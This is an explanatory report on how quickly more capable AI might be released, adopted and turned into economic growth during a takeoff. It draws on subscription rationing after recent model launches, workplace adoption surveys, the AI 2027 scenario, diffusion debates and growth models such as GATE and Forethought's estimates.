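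The concession was smaller than it looked. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that Anthropic ended a temporary bonus on the same day, which cut regular limits by 33%. Subscribers could still spend half of their allowance on Fable 5, but that half was now a third smaller. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* says the same division between plans applies to Fable 5.2, apart from some extra usage for a limited time after launch.

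OpenAI ran into a similar problem after it released GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September, it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 monthly plan, citing "unprecedented" demand. The company had expanded its computing 9.5-fold since 2023 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). According to Bao (2026), reporting for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, an OpenAI executive had earlier told users not to worry because the company had enough compute. The executive later admitted that he had underestimated Astra.

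Bao explains how a better model can cause a shortage even if the number of customers barely changes. Demand for tokens is roughly the number of agents people run, multiplied by the tasks per agent and the tokens per task. A more capable model can raise all three, and if each rises by half, demand more than triples. In a takeoff, efficiency would have to improve as fast as demand grows just to keep queues from getting longer.

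OpenAI reopened the $200 plan on 29 September with a smaller allowance for new subscribers. Constantin (2026), in *'A new renaissance of creativity'*, reports that OpenAI was halving the plan's allowance, with the cut reaching existing subscribers on 30 October. OpenAI also launched a $500 plan on 29 September, with the highest allowance and an Ultrafast mode that uses up that allowance at eight times the standard rate.

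OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributes the smaller allowance to "increasingly efficient models". If each task used half as much of the allowance, a customer with half the allowance could do as much as before but would gain nothing from the improvement, and OpenAI would have the spare chips. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, sees the new plans as a sign of scarce computing, which fits the pause in sign-ups less than three weeks earlier. A later version of *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists more usage for the $100 and $500 plans, so the shortage may have eased.

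Neither company rationed its model by refusing to sell it. Businesses that paid by the token could use Astra throughout, and Fable 5 whenever it was on sale. People on cheaper subscriptions lost the most, so if chips run short in a takeoff, the first sign might be that anyone can buy the best model but few can afford to use it all day.

### The release pattern in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a much larger gap between what a company has and what it sells. In late 2026, a fictional company called OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper than its main model. In January 2027 it has a better model, Agent-2, but keeps it in-house. OpenBrain publicly says this is because Agent-2 is dangerous, but it mostly wants to use the model for its own research.

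In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain develops Agent-3 in March. In July, as American rivals approach the level OpenBrain had reached in January, it releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but costs a tenth as much and is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4 and is making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, while the public still has Agent-3-mini.

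The four months between Agent-3 and its cheaper version are close to the fifteen weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Willison's account of the July subscriptions also resembles OpenBrain's decision to release a model when rivals got close. But Anthropic sold the public the same underlying model its vetted partners used, rather than a weaker copy. Before that, it let dozens of outside organisations use Mythos Preview. Anthropic's evidence of danger was also specific enough for software makers to check, since they had to repair the flaws.

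The scenario is right that outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding a system because it is dangerous or to get ahead. The company would behave much the same in either case, and it may have both motives. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on how far companies have automated AI research, because current rules mostly don't cover systems that companies use only internally.

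In December 2025, Kokotajlo and several of his co-authors revised their forecasting model and moved the full automation of coding several years later, mainly because they expected less help from AI before that point. The revision changed the forecast timing of the takeoff, but gave no new reason to expect a company in OpenBrain's position to release its systems sooner.

### A fifteen-week delay during a takeoff

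Suppose a company releases each model fifteen weeks after its staff start using it. METR found that the length of tasks AI models can do, called their time horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly sixteen weeks. At today's pace, the staff would have a model that can do tasks about twice as long as the public's model can. If AI progress sped up and the company kept the same delay, the gap would grow very quickly.

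| Pace of AI progress | Progress the public is missing, at today's pace | Staff's advantage in time horizon | Delay that would limit the advantage to two times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 15 weeks | 1.9 times | 16 weeks |
| Twice as fast | 30 weeks | 3.8 times | 8 weeks |
| 5 times as fast | 1.4 years | 28 times | 3 weeks |
| 10 times as fast | 2.9 years | About 770 times | 11 days |

In the bottom row, the public would be as far behind as someone today who could use only the models of January 2024. In Chan and colleagues' optimistic calculation, progress reaches this pace within about a year and a half of full automation. At Agent-4's pace in *AI 2027*, a fifteen-week delay would leave the public fifteen years behind in algorithmic progress.

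A company could shorten some of the delay by using AI to prepare its releases. Anthropic already has an automated system that spends hundreds of turns trying to break through a model's safeguards. The company built and deployed the new classifier within three weeks of the government's order. Better AI could probably do this work much faster.

Other steps depend on people and institutions. Software makers have to fix flaws and get customers to install the fixes. Government evaluators need time to test a model and decide how to respond to the results. Fable 5's suspension over a technique that Anthropic considered minor lasted 19 days. At ten times today's pace, a company would make more than six months' worth of today's progress in that time. In biology, defence could take longer still. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread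 by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

If the release delay stayed at fifteen weeks, customers would still wait that long for each new ability. A company could skip several generations of systems and prepare only the newest for sale, which would save work without making customers wait longer.

The result would be very different if the company stopped releasing new models until the takeoff was over. It would have a strong reason to do this, because its chips and best system would be most valuable for research when progress was fastest. A close rival might force it to keep selling, as seems to have happened with Fable 5 in July. But a company several doublings ahead could satisfy most customers with an older model and still have the best product on the market.

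## How quickly do organisations take up AI that is already on sale?

In late 2026, about a quarter of American businesses used AI, and more than half of American employees used it at work at least occasionally. Neither figure measures how much AI has changed the work. People usually get access to a new technology first, then try it, then use it regularly, and eventually reorganise their work around it. The largest gains in output tend to come in that last stage.

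The business figure comes from the US Census Bureau, as Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The polling company Gallup publishes the employee figures on its page *Artificial Intelligence*. The best-known source on profits is a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by the consultancy McKinsey, which Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues describe in *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). OpenAI announced its user numbers in September.

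| Stage | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 49% | US employees who say their employer has integrated AI | Gallup, August |
| Trial | 53% | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | Gallup, August |
| Trial | 25% | US businesses that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Census, via Lichtenberg |
| Regular use | 1.2 billion | People worldwide who use OpenAI's products in a given week | OpenAI, September |
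| Regular use | 32% | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a week | Gallup, August |
| Regular use | 16% | US employees who use AI at work daily | Gallup, August |
| Reorganised work | About 28% | Respondents at AI-using organisations that have fundamentally redesigned workflows | Calculated from Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Reorganised work | 14% | US employees at AI-using employers who strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done | Gallup, May |
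| Measured output | 37% | Respondents who attribute any operating profit to AI | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Measured output | 6% | Respondents who attribute at least 5% of operating profit, and "significant" value, to AI | Tinkoff and colleagues |

The 28% combines two groups. Nearly three quarters of the most successful 6% had redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. McKinsey, which sells advice on redesigning work, concludes that companies need to do so to profit from AI. That may well be true, but the successful group contained only 92 people, and companies that are already doing well can more easily afford a redesign.

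### Why the figures do not conflict

The Census Bureau counts each business once, regardless of its size. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed about 117,000 responses from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 18% of businesses used AI, but that these businesses accounted for 32% of employment. Large businesses were still more likely to use AI in October 2026, when about 41% of those with at least 250 employees did so, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

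Employees also use AI that their employer never chose. In the winter survey, businesses accounting for 41% of employment reported that workers used AI for some of their tasks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a separate survey from about the same time, in which 41% of individual workers said they used generative AI for work. Both figures could be exactly right only if every employee at those businesses used AI and almost nobody elsewhere did, so the people who fill in the Census form probably don't know about much of their colleagues' AI use. Only about one business in ten responded to the winter survey, which is another reason not to treat its figures as precise.

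Measured adoption also depends on the wording of the survey question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about "any of its business functions", so a business counts if its accountant uses a chatbot to draft a letter. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of businesses answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% with the new wording. Part of the apparent growth from 3.7% to 25% therefore comes from the change in the question. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The latest figure probably reflects that wording, and nobody yet knows whether it affected the answers.

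McKinsey's respondents come from a very different population. More than a third work for companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue, and 89% say their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function. The 37% who report an effect on operating profit include people whose companies earned only slightly more because of AI. OpenAI's figure counts anyone in the world who opened one of its products even once that week, including students and people planning holidays. A billion people can therefore use AI every week while most American businesses report not using it.

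### Why time saved may not raise output

The survey of individual workers that Allen cites also measures how long people use AI. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs by May 2026. Across all workers, including those who don't use it, generative AI accounted for only 6.3% of working hours and saved 2.2% of working hours. If users work 40 hours a week, the average user spends about five and a half of them with AI and saves about two.

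AI use varies widely between workers. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults over the summer for *AI and Time at Work*. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved, while 55% of workers used AI less than once a month. People's estimates of their own time savings are unreliable, but errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

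Saved time also has to produce something the employer can measure. An employee who finishes a report two hours early might write another, or might wait for a manager to approve the first one. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate. Faster writing won't speed up a project much if the slow part is getting people to agree.

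This helps to explain why individuals are more enthusiastic about AI than their companies' accounts would justify. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents who used AI in their roles said it had improved their own productivity. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Goldman Sachs found a gain of about 30% in two specific uses but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, March). Even if workers turned all their saved time into extra output, a saving of 2.2% built up over several years would be hard to detect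 in national statistics.

Companies have become better at predicting their use of AI, though not its consequences. In late 2023, American businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%, according to TechInformed. The latest share is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, however, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a year later that it had. The executives in the four-country survey expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. Their record gives little reason to rely on that forecast, but it is very modest given the supposed boom in AI.

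### Faster growth among heavy users

Regular use is growing faster than occasional use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that in August 2025, 45% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 23% a few times a week and 10% daily. A year later the figures were 53%, 32% and 16%. Daily use grew by about 60%, which is rapid for a workplace technology. Over a similar period, the share of McKinsey's respondents reporting any effect on profit did not change, even though the best models became far more capable.

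Revenue measures only paid use of AI, while surveys also count people who try a free chatbot. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $100 million at the start of 2024, $1 billion a year later and $9 billion at the end of 2025. In April 2026 the company announced that this figure had passed $30 billion, more than triple what it was just over three months earlier.

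Revenue can grow this much faster than the number of users because some users spend far more than others. A programmer who once asked a chatbot a few questions a day might now keep several agents working all afternoon. The programmer would give Gallup the same answer as before, but the employer's bill could be a hundred times larger. Programming is unusually well suited to such heavy use because the work is already digital, tests can catch many of the mistakes, and one person can start without asking the rest of the company to change anything. In McKinsey's survey, 31% of respondents at large companies said they were scaling up their use of coding agents.

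But provider revenue measures what customers spend, and a company can spend a lot on AI without producing more. Some of the money pays for experiments that produce nothing useful. Some of Anthropic's growth came from winning customers from rivals, which doesn't increase total use. The company also started from a very small base. Its April revenue was equivalent to about 0.1% of American economic output, and some of it came from abroad. If revenue grew tenfold a year from its level at the end of 2025, it would reach $9 trillion by the end of 2028, so either growth slows well before then or AI becomes a large part of the world economy within two years.

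Paid use can grow extremely quickly among people who are ready for it, but the surveys suggest that most organisations are not yet ready.

### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known explanation for this is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They argue that people confuse several processes that move at different speeds:

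- Invention: researchers develop better methods and more capable models.
- Application: companies turn a model into a product that does a particular job reliably.
- Adoption: people and organisations learn to use the product and change their routines, rules and staffing to suit it.

Benchmarks mostly measure invention. A model that passes a law exam can answer many legal questions, but a law firm also needs a product that protects clients' secrets, finds the right documents and makes mistakes that a lawyer can catch. Developers can find out what goes wrong only by watching people use it. The firm then has to decide who checks the work, how to charge for it and how to train junior lawyers who no longer do the routine tasks. Better models might speed up invention enormously while barely affecting how quickly firms make these changes.

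Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people, and should be. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the health software company Epic sold to American hospitals. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. A hospital therefore has good reason to insist on a long trial before trusting such a tool. Developers of self-driving cars also have good reason to go slowly, because they need experience on real roads to find rare dangers and can't responsibly gather it all at once.

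The strongest version of this argument accepts that models may keep improving quickly, and claims that the remaining delays come from learning, trust, law and organisation. Evidence on who uses AI supports it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares actual use with several well-known predictions of which work AI could affect. The predictions explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in use between occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules, compliance requirements or weaker technical skills. Workers in jobs with a lot of freedom to decide how to work often used it more than predicted.

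Critics replied that ChatGPT had spread faster than almost any earlier product. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a September 2025 follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that releasing a product is different from changing what people do with it. For example, in August 2025, eleven months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using one on a typical day. But the share rose to 7% within days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 that month, with software that chose automatically when to use reasoning. Part of the delay had come from making users choose a reasoning model from a menu, which most of them never opened.

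They also replied that "normal" does not mean trivial. Electricity and the internet are normal technologies in their sense, and both transformed society. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system, if deployed soon, would not be a normal technology. Their disagreement is then largely about whether and when such a system will exist, which the adoption figures of 2026 cannot settle.

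The thesis that organisations adopt AI slowly describes the average organisation well. It fits programming less well, because individual programmers have adopted each new generation of tools within months and companies have paid for them. Hospitals and software firms are adopting the same models at very different speeds, so a single rate for the whole economy hides large differences between industries.

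### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of electric power, which the economist Paul David described in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity did not start rising sharply until the 1920s. David linked roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

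A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft running through the building. Belts connected the shaft to every machine, so managers arranged machines according to how much power they needed and often spread them over several floors. The first factories to adopt electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

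The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, switch off the ones they weren't using and move to lighter, single-storey buildings. But demolishing a working factory to get these benefits made no sense, so many owners waited until their old buildings and equipment wore out. Engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories.

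Most organisations now seem to use AI as those early factories used electricity when they replaced the engine but kept the belts. A company might give its staff a chatbot, for example, but keep the same meetings, approvals and job descriptions. Bonney and colleagues found that, among businesses that use AI, 57% use it in no more than three functions and 66% use it only to help people with their existing tasks.

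The comparison with electrification helps explain how adoption happens, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will also take forty years. Companies can run AI on the computers and internet connections they already have, and they don't have to wait for a building to wear out before changing an approval process. However, electric motors were changing fairly little by the 1920s, whereas a manager who redesigns a department around this year's AI may have to do it again next year, which could encourage some companies to wait. Electrification is also only one case, and people who expect slow diffusion tend to choose it because it was slow.

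### What these data can show about a takeoff

All of this evidence concerns AI that still needs people to set its tasks, supply missing context and check its work. A takeoff would produce much stronger systems, which might do some of the work of installing themselves. We cannot rule this out from the surveys, because nobody has yet tried to adopt such a system.

Some delays in adopting AI have little to do with how good it is. Only 26% of American employees say their organisation has communicated a clear plan for AI, and one in five of McKinsey's respondents say costs have limited its use. A better model would not by itself give a company a plan or a larger budget. Most organisations still make only limited use of AI, even though it is on general sale, prices have fallen and many employees already find it helpful. Someone who expects the next generation to spread within weeks needs to explain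 which of these delays would disappear.

Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is probably better evidence that the researchers had not thought the two questions through together than of how long adoption would take. It is hard to believe that the world would take that long to use such machines, and the wording of the questions alone can move the answers by a decade or more. The capability forecast also predates most of the progress of the past three years.

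The data also arrive late. McKinsey finished its survey on 8 June 2026, the day before Anthropic released Fable 5, so its profit figures reflect older models. If a company needs a year to buy a system, fit it into its work and see the effect in its accounts, the best models by then can do tasks about ten times as long as when the company started, at the current rate of progress. At twice that rate, the tasks would be about a hundred times as long. AI providers' revenue would probably rise sooner, because a few thousand heavy users can raise their spending in an afternoon. During the first months of a takeoff, AI companies' sales could therefore soar while surveys of profits and productivity still looked much as they do now.

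## Would much more capable AI spread faster than earlier technology?

In work that people do on computers, much more capable AI would probably spread faster than any earlier technology, partly because it could help install itself. It would spread more slowly where somebody has to test it on patients, build a factory or accept legal responsibility for its mistakes. How fast the whole economy changes depends largely on how much this slower work delays the rest.

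### Patel and Amodei on diffusion

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case for very fast adoption while interviewing Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel suggested that "diffusion is cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argued that if AI could do a person's job, companies should find it easier to take on than a person. Employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring is slow and they can't be sure how good a candidate is. An AI worker could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its other copies. Once the company had vetted one copy, it could take on as many more as it liked.

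Amodei replied by citing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It is extremely easy to set up, yet developers at start-ups adopt new features many months before a large food company does. At the large company, the legal and security teams have to approve the product, somebody has to convince the leadership that it is worth perhaps $50 million, and managers have to plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Someone may also need to change permissions or rewrite old software, which the model can do once a person asks it to.

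Even so, large companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, and some were taking shortcuts in their purchasing process. Amodei therefore expects AI to spread faster than any previous technology, "but not infinitely fast". He told Patel that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two after AI reached the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center". He could imagine it taking five years but doubted it would.

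The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Patel accepted that adoption would cause a slight delay. He objected to the claim that AI is already almost at human level and that only slow adoption hides it, and Amodei agreed that AI isn't at that point. Patel has spent years trying to give AI models simple jobs, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He rates the results at about seven out of ten and can't coach a model over several months as he would a new employee, and better purchasing rules wouldn't fix either problem.

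The comparison with hiring also overlooks the professional qualifications, references, standard contracts and insurance that a company relies on when it hires an accountant, all of which took decades to develop. The company's first AI accountant needs some equivalent, but the company has to arrange this only once. Suppose approval takes nine months, whether the company wants one AI worker or a thousand. The first might start later than a human recruit would, which fits Amodei's view, but the other 999 could start on the same day as the first, which fits Patel's.

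### Routes around slow adopters

More capable AI could do much of its own integration. A model that operates a computer through the screen, as a person does, doesn't need a special connection to every program. Amodei told Patel that unreliable computer use was one thing holding back deployment, although scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. A better model could also rewrite old software and answer the security team's questions. But a well-run company would not let it approve its own access to the payroll system, so approvals might take as long as before even if the technical work shrank from months to days.

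New companies could avoid some of those approvals. Patel argued that if JPMorgan or the drug company Moderna didn't want to use a country of geniuses, the geniuses could start their own company. A new firm has no old software to replace and no established departments to persuade, and its lower costs would put pressure on older rivals.

A new firm with 0.1% of a market would still have to increase its sales 500-fold to reach half of it, assuming the market stays the same size. That takes 5.7 years if sales triple every year and 2.7 years if they grow tenfold every year. These rates roughly span Amodei's guess for how fast revenue from extremely capable AI might grow. Many new firms could start at once, which would shorten the process. But in banking or medicine they would all need licences, and customers may hesitate to trust a six-month-old company with their savings.

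AI providers could also sell finished products or charge for results. Amodei pointed out to Patel that one customer might use a few tokens to get advice to restart a computer, while a drug company might use a few to learn how to improve a molecule, which could be worth tens of millions of dollars. A provider that developed the medicine itself wouldn't have to persuade a drug company to change how it works.

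Claude Code shows how this can happen with software. Anthropic built it for its own engineers, saw how quickly they adopted it, and then sold it to customers. But Amodei, who trained in biology, said Anthropic had none of the resources it would need to launch a pharmaceutical company. It could acquire them, but it would still face the same trials and regulators as any other drug company. This route is therefore fastest for software, which customers already adopt quickly.

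### Limits that intelligence alone may not remove

Most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work, as Patel noted, so better drug design would help a lot. Suppose trials take six years and one drug in ten succeeds. If AI raised the success rate to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, but patients would still wait six years for each one. Amodei expects trials to become much faster, though not instant, and worries that the number of new drugs will overwhelm the approval process. His example is COVID vaccines, which took about a year and a half to reach everyone despite the emergency.

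Some delays come from regulation. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that they had to give at least 15 days' public notice, which a better vaccine would not have shortened.

Construction takes longer. Forethought estimates that a power plant or high-tech factory takes about one to three years to build, ignoring permits, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. Better planning could bring more projects closer to that speed. Permits could add to the delay, but Forethought argues that slow approval would put a country at a severe disadvantage if its rivals were growing quickly. If even one country waived its permits, it might soon have most of the world's industry.

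Building trust also takes time. Suppose a hospital will let AI prescribe without supervision only when it is 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000. It would need about 30,000 supervised cases without a serious error. At 100 cases a day, that takes 300 days, and longer if the harm appears months later. A hundred such hospitals could collect the cases in three days if they trusted each other's records and treated similar patients. A more capable model would be more likely to pass the test, but the test would require just as many cases.

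Someone also has to pay when the AI is wrong. A model can draft a contract that makes its provider liable, but the provider has to sign it, and an insurer may want a history of claims before setting a price. Amodei is less worried about regulation in rich countries than about the benefits reaching poor countries, and places such as rural Mississippi, late. He told Patel that regulators find it hard to stop a product when it is clearly the best available and there is a lot of money to be made.

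### Weak links in the wider economy

Suppose a company takes 100 days to bring a product to market. AI makes 80 days of that work instant, and the other 20 days stay the same. The whole process is then five times as fast, and further improvements in AI make no difference unless they shorten those 20 days. If AI made that work only ten times as fast instead of instant, the process would take 28 days, so most of the gain comes long before the work becomes instant.

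This is Amdahl's law, which also limits AI research. Some economists apply it to the whole economy and call the slowest parts weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links could speed up the harm from AI even as they slow the benefits, because an attacker has to break only one.

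Jones expects AI to keep improving rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). His forecasts come from a model he built with his colleague Christopher Tonetti. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. The main benefit of automation has therefore been to move work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. They estimate that automation accounts for around half of past growth (Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026).

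Forecasts vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones allows for.

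That is the main point of disagreement. The fivefold limit on speedup holds only while 20% of the work can't be automated. If that share falls to 10%, the limit is tenfold, and at 1% it is a hundredfold. A fast takeoff could shrink the share quickly in office work, but it would do less to shorten fixed delays such as a 15-day notice period.

### GATE

Weak links also matter less if people can move to the work that remains, or if extra work on one task partly makes up for a shortage on another. Both effects are important in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy. In GATE, investment in chips and research lets AI do more tasks and adds digital workers. This raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

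GATE's default value for how easily one task can substitute for another (ρ = -0.65) is almost the same as in Tadepalli's model of AI research. If people move to the tasks that only they can do, which make up a share h of all tasks, total effective labour can rise by a factor of at most h^(1/ρ - 1), the same limit as in his model. If they stay in their old tasks, the limit is lower, h^(1/ρ). The table compares these limits with the simple weak-link rule, 1/h.

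| Share of tasks AI can do | Simple weak-link rule | GATE's substitution, people stay | GATE's substitution, people move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 12 times | 59 times |

If buildings and machines kept pace, 2.5 times as much labour would be enough for about five years of growth at 20% a year. This helps to explain why *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) found that growth in the model could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated only 30% of tasks. To pass 30% a year, AI had to automate roughly 50% to 70%. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated when investors were uncertain about AI, developers captured less of the benefit from their research, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks.

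The model allows for some physical delay, because building up chips and other capital too quickly raises costs. But it assumes that organisations adopt an AI as soon as it can do a job. It treats manual and office work alike, so it doesn't account for the time needed to develop and build robots. It also assumes that a single benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions, which leaves out delays such as a company withholding an AI system or a customer spending a year on legal review.

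Some of GATE's results are unrealistic. With the default settings, growth reaches 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The model's planner would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the multi-year $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. But the model also leaves out one large benefit of AI, which is faster research in other fields. GATE is useful evidence that weak links need not prevent very fast growth, but it cannot show how quickly organisations would adopt AI.

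### A century of progress in a decade

Forethought focuses on the benefit that GATE omits. It argues that once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, the world would probably make as much technological progress in under ten years as it would in 100 years at recent rates. That much progress would make the economy about 3.5 times as productive.

The argument compares how much research this would take with how much AI could supply:

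1. Allowing for duplicated work, Forethought estimates that the world needs about 21.5 times as much research effort to make progress ten times as fast.
2. To keep up that pace for a decade as ideas get harder to find, research effort must also grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29.
3. Together, these require roughly 620 times as much research effort by the end of the decade.

The human research workforce grows by about 4% a year. In Forethought's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human research effort, or about ten million-fold in a decade. This scenario has no software intelligence explosion and no further growth in training compute. For that much research, the formula gives more than 300 years of progress.

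Researchers also need laboratories, materials and time for experiments. Labour accounts for about 70% of research spending, so in one version of Forethought's formula, thinking contributes 70% of research effort and physical inputs contribute the rest. If the physical inputs didn't grow at all, a century of progress in a decade would require about 7,400 times as much thinking instead of 620 times, and a ten-million-fold increase would still be far more than enough.

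But this formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. If thinking and equipment were as hard to substitute for each other as tasks are in GATE, unlimited thinking with a fixed stock of equipment would raise research effort only 6.4-fold. Progress would speed up about fourfold at first, and the speedup would shrink as ideas got harder to find. Forethought's conclusion depends on either easy substitution or a large increase in equipment. Nobody has evidence from anything close to this scale.

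Forethought replies that a huge AI workforce would design far better experiments, reanalyse old data and use simulations. People could move into laboratory work, and robots could later take it over. It also points out that a century of progress is an average over all fields, so faster progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slower progress in medicine. Averaging makes the claim easier to defend but less relevant to customers, since a patient gains little from a century of progress in mathematics. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, shows that the effect of AI on a research field depends on how many of the field's tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strongly the remaining tasks hold the field back.

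Forethought also expects industry to expand rapidly once AI and skilled robots can replace almost all human labour. At present, extra machines eventually need extra people to run them. Automated factories could build more factories, power stations and robots without that limit. In one example, a set of automated factories could build an equal set in two years at full capacity. If it uses 75% of its capacity this way, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

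That is extremely fast for heavy industry, but automated factories that began with 1% of the world's industrial capacity would still need about sixteen and a half years to match all of today's industry. Forethought thinks doubling times could fall to months. It calculates that a $100,000 robot could do work worth $250,000 a year, because it would work about five times as many hours as someone on a $50,000 salary. After $25,000 in annual running costs, the robot would pay for itself in less than six months. But this assumes the price of the work stays the same, and it would probably fall once millions of robots were competing to do it.

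### Feedback between industries

AI could also accelerate growth through smaller improvements in many industries at once. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better software might help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips would let software researchers run more experiments. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback loop. Growth keeps accelerating if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

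In one simulation where AI does all software research but automation in other sectors is only 5%, growth becomes infinite within six years. Real growth cannot be infinite, but the result suggests that a little automation in other sectors could have a large effect on growth. Weak links do not prevent this outcome in the model if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

But the 5% is an assumption about adoption, and the simulation doesn't show how long companies would take to reach it. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues' summary for a general audience, says the wider benefits depend on deployment throughout the economy. The economic loop also takes time, because a company can't use this year's extra earnings to run experiments in a laboratory that builders won't finish until next year.

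Models like this usually assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because a project can be divided into only so many useful pieces. Its author still thinks automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion.

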